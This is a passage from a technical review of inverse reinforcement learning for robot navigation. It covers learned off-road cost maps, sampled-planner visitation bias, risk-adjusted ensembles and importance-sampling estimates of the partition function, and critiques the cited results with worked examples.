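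The multi-scale network's rate of 0.206 is probably optimistic. Adding more collision paths can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, so a new type of obstacle could only raise the rate or leave it the same. The hand-made map was also at a disadvantage because it has no threshold to adjust and the test counted its unknown cells as blocked, which may account for some of its 0.441. Even so, a vehicle that rejects one driven path in five would get stuck much less often than one that rejects more than two in five.

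### A miscalibrated lidar

The researchers also tested the effect of a small error in the vehicle's record of how one lidar is mounted. A 1° pitch error shifts the measured ground height by about 17 cm at a distance of 10 m. The two lidars then give different heights for flat ground, and the difference grows with distance. The hand-made rule treats the resulting height variance as an obstacle, so it blocked 97.1% of the driven paths, compared with 52.5% for the multi-scale network.

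The network does better because it learns from people who drove over ground that produces these misleading measurements. This only works if the fault is already in the training data, as it seems to have been here. The test doesn't show what would happen if a lidar shifted after training. The network's 0.525 is also still worse than the hand-made map's 0.441 with correct calibration, so the calibration is still worth fixing.

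### Blurred costs around obstacles

All three networks smoothed the costs around obstacles. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner attribute this to the demonstrations, in which people mostly drive down the middle of a path. Training therefore concentrates on the features of open ground, and the network learns little about what the edges look like.

As in the grid tasks, the network gets no correction in cells that neither the demonstrations nor the model's own plans visit. A 15 m path crosses about 60 of the grid's 10,000 cells, and the plans mostly stay near it. Once the cost beside a wall is high enough to keep the model's plans away, the data provide very little information about whether the cost should start to rise 20 cm or 80 cm from the wall, so the map is least reliable where a vehicle drifts towards the wall.

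They propose two remedies but test neither. One is to borrow from DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, an expert shows what to do in the situations it gets into, and those corrections are added to the training data. This would provide demonstrations near obstacles but take more of the expert's time. The other is to train on negative examples, such as artificial collision paths. These take less effort to produce, although someone has to work out which collisions to include.

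In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) tried a third remedy on the same dataset. They first trained the multi-scale network to reproduce the hand-made cost map, which gives an error signal in every cell, and then refined it with the demonstrations. Pretraining lowered the path distance from 0.218 to 0.182, while the negative log-likelihood only fell from 47.5 to 46.8. These values come from shorter trajectories, so they are not comparable with the likelihoods in the table. Pretraining also raised precision, the share of paths classified as free that were actually free.

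The hand-made map has errors because it is based on the range of heights in each cell. A slope or an underpass has a large range and is marked as blocked, while a flight of stairs can stay under the limit and be marked as drivable. In the researchers' examples, the pretrained network produced sharper obstacle edges than the one trained from random weights, and it correctly marked slopes as drivable and stairs as blocked. The demonstrations could therefore correct errors in the map that the network started from. These are individual examples, though, and the researchers don't report how often the network gets stairs right.

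In the same pictures, all the learned maps, with or without pretraining, show extra obstacles from about 13 m away, which is the length of the demonstrations. These obstacles are a side effect of training, which raises the cost beyond that distance because the planner sometimes explores there but no demonstration does. Wulfmeier and colleagues present this as a way of choosing how far to trust the sensors. That is a reasonable use of the effect, but the cost at 14 m reflects where the researchers cut the recordings rather than the ground itself.

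In examples from *Watch This*, pedestrians stand out in the height-variance input but disappear from the learned cost map. This is probably because they had moved by the time the cart arrived, so the demonstrations often pass through places where someone had been standing. The researchers consider this an advantage, since a separate part of their planner adjusts the speed for moving obstacles. A planner that relied on the cost map alone would treat a pedestrian as open ground.

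A more recent project supports adding information about every cell. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, trained a network on satellite images, aerial lidar and GPS tracks of off-road driving. They tested whether its map separated routes that many people had driven from little-used alternatives between the same two points. The average difference was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the tracks and mapped roads were the only training signals. It rose to 0.200 when they added rough targets for every cell, calculated from slope, sudden height changes and laser reflection strength. Their method isn't IRL and has no planner in training, so it lacks the signal that IRL gets when a plan goes somewhere the driver didn't. The comparison still suggests that driven paths alone provide little information about the rest of the map.

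### Adding the vehicle's motion

The network in *Watch This* gives the same costs whether the cart is standing still or moving at full speed. In *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict where an off-road vehicle would go next, which depends on how it is already moving. For example, a slow vehicle may well turn at a junction, while a fast one will probably go straight on.

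Zhang and colleagues kept only position in the state and fed the motion into the reward network as an input. Including velocity in the state would be the more obvious solution, but it would make the planning in every update far slower. Their grid covers 80 m × 80 m with 1 m cells, so it has 6,400 states, and allowing ten speeds along each axis would multiply that number by 100.

Their network has two stages. The first takes the maximum height, height variance and average colour of each cell as input. Colour helps because a rough, light green patch is probably tall grass, which the vehicle can drive through. This stage uses dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their weights, so they cover a wide area without shrinking the grid. Each value in its 25 output maps depends on roughly 20 × 20 cells.

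The second stage combines these maps with five more. Three describe the vehicle's motion over the last five seconds, giving its velocity along each axis and the curvature of its path, and each has the same value in every cell. The other two give each cell's position relative to the vehicle. The network needs these positions because its filters work the same way in every cell and can't otherwise distinguish a cell in front of the vehicle from one behind it.

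Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the network on about 30 km driven by more than five people. The likelihoods here are per step, and lower values are again better.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.35 | 25.62 |
| Deep IRL without motion | 1.33 | 25.46 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.87 | 10.54 |
| Kalman filter | – | 9.12 |
| Deep IRL with motion | 0.69 | 6.71 |

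A likelihood score of 0.69 means the model gives the driver's actual step a probability of about one half, out of four possible directions. Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the next action directly from the same inputs, gives that step a probability of about 0.42. The Kalman filter ignores the terrain and extends the vehicle's current motion, which works well because many of the recorded paths are nearly straight. The network's path distance is 26% lower than the filter's, a rough indication of how much terrain information improves the predictions.

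Without motion, Zhang and colleagues' deep IRL is hardly better than random. It predicts the next stretch of driving without a goal, so terrain can show where the trail is but not which way the vehicle will go, and the predictions spread out both ways. This doesn't mean that the network in *Watch This* was useless, because the planner there knows the goal, which determines the direction along the path. Zhang and colleagues' version without motion also drops the whole second stage, including the position maps, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from motion alone. Vijayakumar and colleagues, who reused the two-stage design for their docking boat, also gave the network maps of the goal.

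The motion inputs make the network more likely to pick up biases from the training data. When most of the demonstrations were straight, it tended to predict straight lines, sometimes regardless of the terrain. Zhang and colleagues therefore balanced the numbers of straight and curved paths, and rotated the data to prevent a bias towards one compass direction.

They also replaced the terrain inputs with a constant value to see what the network had learned about motion. The predictions formed a cone in front of the vehicle that varied with its speed. A real vehicle at speed cannot turn sharply, but the grid model allows a step in any of the four directions, so the reward has to account for this limit. That is fine for predicting the same vehicle's motion, but the reward then reflects the vehicle's handling as well as the driver's preferences, so it may not suit a vehicle that handles differently.

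A network can also output speed. *Watch This* leaves the choice of speed to a later planning step, while *TravSUITE* (2026), an off-road method, uses a map with a cost and a maximum speed for every cell.

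## Off-road cost maps trained with sampled planners

An all-terrain vehicle at speed cannot turn on the spot, so a planner that predicts its path must track its heading, speed and steering angle as well as its position. Each extra variable multiplies the number of states that exact dynamic programming has to sweep over, which is why Zhang and colleagues left motion out of the state. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, kept motion in the planner and estimated the expected state visits from sampled trajectories instead of computing them exactly. They then trained the network on the usual difference between demonstrated and expected visits.

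### One update with a sampling planner

Their planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). *Less Is More* (2026) describes MPPI as drawing many random sequences of commands, predicting where each one leads with a model of the vehicle, scoring the results with a cost function, and shifting the next round of samples towards the lower-cost sequences. MPPI doesn't need the derivative of the cost function, and because it generates every trajectory with the vehicle model, no trajectory contains a turn that is impossible under that model.

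One update goes like this:

1. Take 7.5 seconds of recorded driving and the lidar map from the moment it begins. The first position becomes the start and the last one the goal.
2. Run the network on the lidar map to get a cost map.
3. Run ten rounds of MPPI with 2,048 trajectories each. A trajectory's cost J is the sum of the map's costs along it, plus a penalty for ending far from the goal.
4. Give each trajectory a weight η that shrinks as J grows.
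5. Add each trajectory's weight to every cell it passes through, which gives the learner's visitation map D_L. Do the same for the driver's path, with a weight of one, to get D_E.
6. Treat D_E − D_L as the gradient of the loss with respect to each cell's cost, and backpropagate it into the network.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, write step 5 as

D_L(g) = (1/Z_vis) Σ_n η_n Σ_j 1[x_{n,j} in g]

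where x_{n,j} is the position of trajectory n at step j, and the bracket counts 1 if that position lies in cell g and 0 otherwise. Z_vis only scales the map so that it sums to one, and is unrelated to the partition function.

Suppose MPPI returns three trajectories with costs of 10, 12 and 20. If the weights are proportional to exp(−J/λ) with λ = 2, they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If the driver took the second route, the cells that only this route crosses have a gradient of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 (before scaling), so gradient descent lowers their cost. Cells that only the first route crosses have a gradient of −0.73, so their cost rises. The cost of cells that only the third route crosses hardly changes, because that route's weight is close to zero.

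Triest and colleagues report that their method takes 0.3 seconds per training example, compared with 2.0 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' method. They took the second figure from Zhang and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the code, so the comparison is rough.

### Bias in the sampled visits

The gradient is the maximum-entropy gradient only if the weighted trajectories follow exp(−J)/Z, which they generally don't. The constant λ is a smaller problem, because dividing every cost by λ only changes the units in which the network learns them. But a network that limits its costs to between 0 and 1, as PATH does, has limited ability to rescale them to compensate.

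A bigger problem is that the weights don't correct for how likely the planner was to sample each trajectory. Suppose a tree stands in the way, both sides are equally easy, and drivers pass it on the left half the time, but MPPI has settled on the left and draws 90% of its samples there. To recover the maximum-entropy distribution, the planner would have to divide each weight by the probability of drawing that trajectory, so that the few samples on the right count for more. Without this correction, D_L puts 90% of the visits on the left, and training raises the cost there. If the sampler kept its 90/10 split and λ were 1, training would stop only when the left side cost ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than the right, even though drivers have no preference. A real sampler responds to the new costs and may switch sides, so the error probably oscillates more than it accumulates.

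Triest and colleagues justify reusing MPPI's weights by arguing that MPPI is already a form of importance sampling, which corrects samples for the distribution they came from. That is true, but its target distribution multiplies exp(−J/λ) by the probability of the commands under the planner's own random noise, so a route that needs unusual steering counts for less than its cost alone would imply. They do reduce the left-or-right problem by planning only 7.5 seconds ahead, to a point the driver reached. They measured how fast the planner runs and how well its paths match the driver's, but not the error in its visit counts.

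*TravSUITE* drops the weights and compares the driver's path with a single lowest-cost trajectory. It presents this as maximum-entropy IRL, but the update follows Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's *Learning to Search* and is closer to that method. In the example with the tree, the single planned path puts all the visits on one side of the tree, and the gradient is zero only when the path covers the same cells as the demonstration.

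Exact counts also contain errors, because the grid model allows turns that the vehicle can't make. For a fast vehicle, noisy counts from a model that respects its turning limits may well be better than exact counts from the grid model.

### Risk-adjusted costs from an ensemble

Triest and colleagues trained 16 networks, picking one at random for each update. After training, all 16 assign a cost to every cell, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) combines these into a single cost using a parameter ν between −1 and 1. The result is the average of all 16 costs at ν = 0, of the highest quarter at ν = 0.75, and of the lowest quarter at ν = −0.75.

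Suppose 12 networks give a patch of grass a cost of 1 and the other four give it 5, while all 16 give a patch of gravel a cost of 2. At ν = 0 both patches cost 2. At ν = 0.75 the grass costs 5 and the gravel still costs 2, so a cautious vehicle stays on the gravel. Raising ν changes a patch's cost only where the networks disagree. All 16 learned from the same hour of driving, and no setting of ν will reveal a mistake they all share.

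On 15 minutes of held-out recordings, the best ensemble's paths had an average distance of 1.79 from the driver's, against 3.22 for a hand-made map that marks tall objects as obstacles. But a linear cost on the same 12 lidar features reached 1.85, and the network without a sigmoid on its output did worse, at 1.97. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the cost from demonstrations, and using a neural network reduced the distance by about another 3%. The network had a clearer advantage in the risk adjustment, because the linear costs hardly changed with ν.

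Triest and colleagues then drove a real all-terrain vehicle around a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh. The safety driver intervened seven times with the hand-made map. With the learned costs, the driver intervened four times at ν = −0.9, three times at ν = 0 and four times at ν = 0.9. These counts are too small to rank the risk settings, and even the largest gap, seven against three, is only modest evidence that the learned costs are better. The routes differed visibly between risk settings. At ν = 0.9 the vehicle detoured around grass about 25 cm high, while at ν = −0.9 it drove through taller patches.

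### Ground that nobody drives on

As in *Watch This*, cells that neither the driver nor the planner visits get no correction. Sampling leaves more of these cells, because it gives zero probability to any cell that no sample enters, while dynamic programming gives every reachable cell at least a tiny probability.

Viswanath and colleagues also trained their long-range map with the path loss alone, which uses only the driven tracks. The resulting map was nearly uniform outside the driven corridor. On 73 held-out pairs of routes, the difference between popular routes and little-used alternatives was only 0.019, compared with 0.200 for the full method. Adding just the terrain targets raised the difference to 0.124.

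The 0.019 difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The network has two output heads, one for the probability that a route passes through a cell and one for how easy the cell is to cross. The path loss applies only to the first head, but the test evaluates the second. As the paper describes the design, the second head had no training signal of its own in the path-only version, so a nearly uniform map is unsurprising. A single-head version, trained on the path loss and all the other targets together, had a difference of 0.094. No version trained the tested map on the path loss alone, which would be the most informative case for IRL.

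The field trials used a Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot. On four routes, operators intervened twice when the robot followed the long-range plan and 14 times when it had only its local planner. This shows the value of a long-range plan, but the trials didn't compare the learned map with another map. On 356 held-out recordings, the closest of four paths planned with the learned map had a Fréchet distance (roughly, the largest gap between two paths followed in order) of 61.3 m from the driven path, compared with 68.4 m for a hand-designed map with weights tuned for each site.

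In *CAMEL*, Viswanath, Sujit and Saripalli (2022) trained a cost map on steering error instead of visit counts. Their system finds a path across the predicted map, converts it into a steering command, and compares that with the human driver's command. Each scene supplies only one number to train a map of 1,120 cells. They trained the network in simulation and ran it on a real rover, which covered 450 m at no more than 0.5 m/s.

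A camera on the rover pointed slightly to one side of its calibrated direction. In the scene shown, the handcrafted map failed completely, while the learned map still gave a usable path. Unlike the miscalibrated lidar in *Watch This*, this fault was not in the training data, so a learned map may be able to tolerate a new error. But a single scene hardly supports the paper's claim that handcrafted maps are now obsolete.

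### Ways to fill in the rest of the map

One remedy is to pull the cost of unvisited cells towards zero, as Lee and colleagues did in earlier work that Triest and colleagues describe. This removes spurious obstacles, but it also gives any hazards in those cells a low cost. Training corrects the mistake if the planner goes there, but a cliff just beyond the planner's reach keeps its low cost.

*TravSUITE* instead gets extra labels from later in the same drive. A bush may hide part of the trail until the vehicle passes it, so the system builds a second map from the whole recording and trains the network to predict that map from what the sensors have seen so far. This task, called inpainting, needs no human labels. It covers cells that came within 10 m of the vehicle, a much wider strip than the tyre tracks. The labels describe the ground's shape and appearance but not its cost, which IRL still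 has to learn.

Inpainting reduced the large network's path distance from 1.77 to 1.39 on held-out recordings from a different part of the main test site, and from 1.54 to 1.40 at a second site. Without inpainting, the large network did worse at both sites than a much smaller one, which scored 1.52 and 1.50, so extra capacity didn't help when the training came only from driven paths. At the second site, a hand-designed cost formula with coefficients tuned by IRL also scored 1.40 on the inpainted map, so the better map seems to have mattered more there than the neural cost.

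The network learns each cell's maximum speed from how fast the drivers crossed it, with a weak target of zero for cells they didn't cross. The planner ignores these limits during training. This keeps training stable, but the costs and speed limits are first used together on the vehicle.

To handle uncertainty, *TravSUITE* uses one network to output probabilities for 32 cost levels in each cell, then applies CVaR to them. The vehicle is more cautious when going fast than when barely moving. The researchers tested four versions on a real vehicle over a snowy 1.4 km course, counting collisions as interventions.

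| Version | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, average cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Inpainting, risk-adjusted cost | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Inpainting, hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Small network, no inpainting | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

The small network gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, so the vehicle drove towards it and got stuck. The inpainting versions kept to the trail. When faced with traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, the version with average costs planned a path straight through them, while the risk-adjusted version went around. The abstract reports 80% fewer navigation errors, but this figure seems to count collisions twice, since interventions alone fell from four to one, or 75%. The hand-designed formula needed no more interventions than the risk-adjusted network and was faster,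 but it did lead to a collision.

Inpainting gives the network information about ground the drivers avoided, while risk adjustment only makes the vehicle avoid ground where the network's predictions are uncertain, some of which may be drivable. The slope targets that Viswanath and colleagues use act on the cost directly, but they bring back some of the hand-written rules that IRL was supposed to replace.

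Pretrained visual features also help, because a network trained on huge numbers of images already represents grass and gravel differently, so a correction on one patch of grass can carry over to others. But these features don't seem to be enough by themselves. The *TravSUITE* versions without inpainting used them as inputs and still had the largest path distances, and Viswanath and colleagues used the same pretrained image encoder in every version of their network, including the one with the nearly uniform map.

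### Different costs for different operators

Drivers also disagree. Meng and colleagues recorded 15 people remotely driving a small vehicle across a hillside near Beijing, where they could take a steep direct route or a gentler detour. The team's network has five heads, each of which outputs a cost map and a speed map. Each head trains on a different random sample of the demonstrations, and no head is assigned to a type of driver.

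A questionnaire score then determines how the system combines the five heads' outputs. For a cautious operator, each cell gets the highest of the five costs and the lowest of the five speeds. For an aggressive one, it gets the average cost and the highest speed. So the aggressive setting never puts a cell's cost below the average, unlike a negative ν in Triest and colleagues' method. The system also sorts costs and speeds separately, so a cell's cost may come from one head and its speed from another.

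The method assumes that disagreement between the heads reflects the difference between cautious and aggressive operators, but the heads may also disagree about ground that is merely rare in the data. On held-out recordings, the method worked well. The aggressive setting's paths were an average of 0.17 m from an aggressive operator's, and the cautious setting's were 0.15 m from a cautious operator's. The wrong setting was off by about 0.6 m, compared with 0.3 m for the neutral setting, so misjudging an operator's preferences is worse than ignoring them. But each group had only one test operator, so it is unclear how well the settings would fit other people.

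Meng and colleagues report no trial in which a vehicle followed the recommended paths. Participants' ratings of the expected workload of remote driving fell from 34.7 to 22.2 on a 100-point scale after they saw the recommendations. Everyone gave the rating without recommendations first, so practice or a wish to please the researchers could account for some of the drop.

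## Estimating the partition function from samples

Triest and colleagues weighted their sampled trajectories by cost but did not correct for how likely the planner was to draw each one. Importance sampling makes that correction. The resulting estimate of Z needs no grid of states or model of how the robot moves, and it works with any cost function, including a neural network.

### Why Z is out of reach

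The maximum-entropy model is P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where c(τ) is the total cost of trajectory τ and Z is the partition function. On a grid, Z can be computed exactly by sweeping over all the states, but a robot arm has far too many states for this. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) had a simulated seven-joint arm push a peg into a hole, a task whose state consists of 26 numbers for the joint angles, the peg's position and their velocities.

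Unknown dynamics are a separate obstacle. When outcomes are random, Z contains the transition probabilities, as in the formula that *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives:

Z = ∫ p(x₁) Π_t p(x_{t+1} | x_t, u_t) exp(−c(x_t, u_t)) dτ

Here x is a state and u is an action. Evaluating this integral requires knowing how the peg behaves when it scrapes the edge of the hole. Without that knowledge, the robot can still try to insert the peg and record what happens.

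### The estimator

Choose some distribution q over trajectories that the robot can sample from, called the background distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average:

Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ

So Z is the expected value of exp(−c)/q when trajectories come from q. With M sampled trajectories, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1/M) Σ_j w_j, where w_j = exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

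The factor w_j is the importance weight. If q produces one trajectory twice as often as another of equal cost, each sample of the first counts half as much as a sample of the second. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives nonzero probability to every trajectory that contributes to Z.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this works without a model of the dynamics. The probability of a sampled trajectory is the probability of its state transitions, D(τ), times the probability π(τ) that the sampling policy chooses its actions. The model's probability for the same trajectory also contains D(τ), so D(τ) cancels, leaving exp(−c(τ))/π(τ). The algorithm only has to know how likely its own policy was to take the actions it took. (For random outcomes, this is still the version of the model that makes the expert too willing to take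 risks.)

Substituting Ẑ into the negative log-likelihood of N demonstrations gives the loss that Finn and colleagues use:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i c(τ_i) + log [(1/M) Σ_j w_j]

The first sum is over the demonstrations and the second is over the samples. Since the derivative of w_j is −w_j · ∂c(τ_j)/∂θ, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = (1/N) Σ_i ∂c(τ_i)/∂θ − Σ_j (w_j / Σ_k w_k) · ∂c(τ_j)/∂θ

Gradient descent lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of each sample in proportion to its share of the total weight. The gradient has the same form as the visitation-count gradient, with the weighted samples in place of the model's exact visits. To train a network, the algorithm backpropagates 1/N through the network for each demonstration and minus the normalised weight for each sample. Because the weights are normalised, q only has to be known up to a constant factor.

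### How much depends on q

Suppose there are only 100 possible trajectories. One has a cost of 0 and the other 99 have a cost of 5, so

Z = 1 + 99 · exp(−5) = 1.667

With uniform sampling, q is 0.01 for every trajectory. Each draw of the low-cost trajectory contributes 1/0.01 = 100, and each draw of any other contributes 0.674. The probability that ten draws all miss the low-cost trajectory is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, in which case the estimate is 0.674, less than half the true value. If exactly one draw selects it, the estimate is about 10.6, more than six times too high. The estimates average to the true value over many batches of ten draws, although each one is far from it.

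If q puts half its probability on the low-cost trajectory and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the term for the low-cost trajectory is 1/0.5 = 2 and the term for each of the others is 0.00674/0.00505 = 1.334. Every estimate therefore lies between 1.334 and 2.

The best q is q(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z, because exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) then equals Z for every trajectory and a single draw gives the exact answer. In the example, this q puts 60% of its probability on the low-cost trajectory. However, this q is also the model's own distribution over trajectories, which the algorithm was designed to avoid computing.

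| | Uniform q | Half on the cheap trajectory | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the cheap trajectory | 100 | 2 | 1.667 |
| Term for any other trajectory | 0.674 | 1.334 | 1.667 |
| Average of log Ẑ over ten draws (true log Z is 0.511) | −0.128 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Draws needed for a standard error of 10% of Z | 3,514 | 4 | 1 |

Uniform sampling needs about 3,500 draws to get a decent estimate of a sum with only 100 terms in it.

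Long trajectories make this worse, because q(τ) is a product over all the time steps. If each of the 100 actions in one trajectory is 10% more likely under the policy than the corresponding action in another, their importance weights differ by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. A few samples can then account for nearly all the total weight.

The third row of the table shows a second problem. The loss contains log Z, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z is biased. Because the logarithm is concave, underestimating Z lowers log Ẑ by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises log Ẑ. On average, log Ẑ is therefore below log Z, by roughly Var(Ẑ)/(2Z²) when the variance is small. The measured loss is too low by the same amount, so a poor q makes a cost function look better than it is.

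The normalised weights are biased too. Suppose the expert takes the low-cost trajectory in 60% of the demonstrations, as often as the model predicts, so the gradient for its cost should be zero. With ten uniform draws, the trajectory's average share of the weight is 0.09, which makes the average gradient 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. Training therefore keeps lowering the cost even though it was already correct.

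### Two early methods with a fixed q

Relative entropy IRL, the method of Boularias and colleagues, starts from a baseline policy. It looks for the distribution over trajectories closest to that of the baseline whose feature counts match the demonstrations to within a tolerance. The solution is

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z

where Q is the distribution under the baseline policy, f(τ) is the trajectory's feature counts and θ holds the weights of a linear reward. With a uniform baseline, this is the maximum-entropy model again. The tolerance allows for having only a few demonstrations, and in the gradient it acts as a constant pull on each weight towards zero. The algorithm draws trajectories once, from any fixed policy, and reuses them as θ changes.

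Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with maximum-entropy IRL that used transition probabilities estimated from sampled trajectories. On a 50×50 grid where 30% of actions failed, the estimated model was so inaccurate that the reward learned with it missed the goal, and the resulting policy earned an average reward of zero. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten uniformly sampled trajectories. Both methods did well on a simulated racetrack, but there maximum-entropy IRL was given the states that could follow each action and only had to estimate how often actions succeeded.

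Another experiment used ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. With ten recorded human catches and 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a policy that caught the ball every time in simulation. This is a hard physical task with continuous states, but the setup made it easier. One reward feature was whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success, and the policy search started from slightly altered recordings of human movements.

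*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) presents path integral IRL, which also learns a linear cost but samples close to the demonstrations. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson used a variant in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC* to learn how carefully a surgical probe should avoid different soft objects. They generate random variations of each demonstration, assume the demonstration is better than all of them, and solve a convex problem for the weights. The algorithm never has to plan with a candidate cost. If a variation deforms no object more than the demonstration does, they replace the demonstration with it, because people's movements are often slightly suboptimal.

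Sampling near the demonstrations avoids wasting most of the draws on implausible trajectories, but it leaves the rest of the space unexplored. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson point out that if every demonstration enters from the front, the data contain nothing about the objects at the back, and the algorithm cannot give those objects a meaningful cost. Their system therefore chooses which demonstrations to request.

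According to Finn and colleagues, Kalakrishnan and colleagues also suggested leaving out the division by q in the importance weights. An earlier path integral method, from Aghasadeghi and Bretl's *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (2011), gives one possible justification. It assumes that the system has more noise in directions where the control cost is lower. The probability of the noise can then replace the control cost, and q cancels only if the samples come from the same noise.

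Finn and colleagues gave both methods neural network costs and tested them on three simulated tasks. More samples generally didn't help, because they all came from the same fixed distribution. Finn and colleagues were promoting a competing method, in which policy optimisation keeps moving q towards low-cost trajectories, but the 100-trajectory example suggests the same thing. If q almost never produces the trajectories that dominate Z, a few hundred extra draws won't include them.

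### When the loss has no minimum

In that example, only 9.6% of batches of ten uniform draws include the low-cost trajectory, so its average share of the weight cannot exceed 9.6%, however low its cost. If the expert takes that trajectory 60% of the time, the average gradient never reaches zero, and training keeps lowering its cost indefinitely.

In the extreme case, the samples include no demonstrations. A flexible network can then lower the cost of the demonstrations without changing the cost of any sample. The first term of the loss falls while log Ẑ stays the same, so the loss has no lower bound. The true Z would prevent this on a finite set of trajectories, because it includes the demonstrations and would grow as their costs fell.

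Linear cost functions are less prone to this. Changing a weight to lower the cost of the demonstrations also lowers the cost of every sample with the same features, which raises Ẑ. A linear function can avoid this effect only if the demonstrations' feature counts lie outside the range that the samples span, for example if the expert is smoother than every sample. A neural network can learn to lower the cost of each demonstration individually, without lowering the cost of the samples.

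Finn and colleagues report that the loss often did become unbounded in practice when they trained on small batches. They fixed it by adding each batch's demonstrations to its samples. To see why this works, take one demonstration with a cost of −L and one sample with a cost of 0, and set q to 1 for both. Without the demonstration among the samples, the loss is

−L + log 1 = −L

With it, the loss is

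−L + log [(exp(L) + 1)/2] = log [(1 + exp(−L))/2]

which never falls below −log 2 ≈ −0.693.

| L | Loss without the demonstration | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.566 |
| 5 | −5 | −0.686 |
| 10 | −10 | −0.693 |

The loss is still bounded below with more samples and other values of q. If the demonstration has density q₀ and there are M other samples, the loss always stays above −log[(M + 1)q₀].

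However, the loss still falls slightly with every increase in L, so no finite L minimizes it. The repair makes the gradient fade once the network has separated the demonstration from the sample, but it doesn't determine the right cost. Learning the right cost requires either samples similar enough to the demonstrations that the network can't easily separate them, or some limit on the network.

### Weighting the demonstrations

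Each demonstration added to the samples needs an importance weight, but the probability that a person would produce it is unknown. Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the demonstrations and use its density as q.

Finn and colleagues also draw samples from several versions of the sampling policy. Weighting each sample by the inverse of its density under the version that produced it is risky. If version 1 gave a trajectory a density of 0.001 and happened to draw it, its weight would include a factor of 1,000, even if version 2 gave the same trajectory a density of 0.5. Finn and colleagues instead divide by the average density over all the versions. With only these two versions, the average is 0.2505, which gives a factor of about 4.

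They tested the weights on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from four known distributions so that they could compare the learned behaviour with them. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, summed to 231 over 100 time steps when the weights used the demonstrations' true densities and 273 when they used the fitted Gaussian. Without the importance weights, the average path was still about right, but the learned behaviour varied far too much.

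This supports keeping the weights and suggests that a rough density for the demonstrations is good enough in a simple system. Finn and colleagues describe the result with the true densities as very close to the true distribution. That seems generous, because the average divergence of 2.3 per time step is the same as between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are about two standard deviations apart.

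### The same problem in energy-based models

The same integral appears in energy-based models of images and other data. An energy-based model gives each data point x an energy E(x) and a probability of exp(−E(x))/Z. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) points out that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case in which x is a trajectory and the energy is its cost. Training lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples from the model.

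Those samples often come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space in small random steps and tends to stay where the energy is low. If the low-energy regions are separate, the chain can take arbitrarily long to get from one to another. Faster approximate samplers may miss some regions, and the model can then wrongly keep a low energy there because nothing raises it. The same failure occurs in a cost map when an area wrongly keeps a low cost because no planned path crosses it.

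Finn, Christiano and colleagues also describe more robust weights. Half the samples come from the demonstrations and half from q, and the denominator is ½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ), where p̃ is an estimate of the demonstrations' density. One choice for p̃ is the current model, exp(−c(τ))/Z. With this choice, no term can exceed 2Z, however rarely q produces the trajectory. In the example with 100 trajectories and a uniform q, the term for the low-cost trajectory drops from 100 to 3.3. Because the weights now contain Z, the algorithm has to learn Z along with the cost. It can do this by training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from samples from q.

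### Recent estimators

Several newer IRL methods use a cruder estimate of Z, or none. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses linear costs and includes the demonstration in the estimate of Z from the start. After each change to the weights, an optimal control solver finds a new trajectory for the current cost. The algorithm accepts the change only if this trajectory is closer to the demonstration, in its features or its cost. In the point-mass tests, the estimate of Z used only two trajectories, the demonstration and the solver's latest.

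Mehrdad and colleagues' method converged within six rounds on three obstacle courses and learned to avoid the obstacles, while path integral IRL, with 20 noisy samples around the demonstration, did not. Their separate weight for each trajectory comes from rewriting the same formula in terms of the change in θ and doesn't correct for how the solver chose the trajectory, though they present it as part of the advantage. The checks seem to matter more, because the method failed completely on the course with four obstacles when they removed the acceptance test and the other additions. A two-term Z can evidently be good enough if the algorithm tests each new cost by planning with it, at least when the cost is linear and the same solver produced the demonstration.

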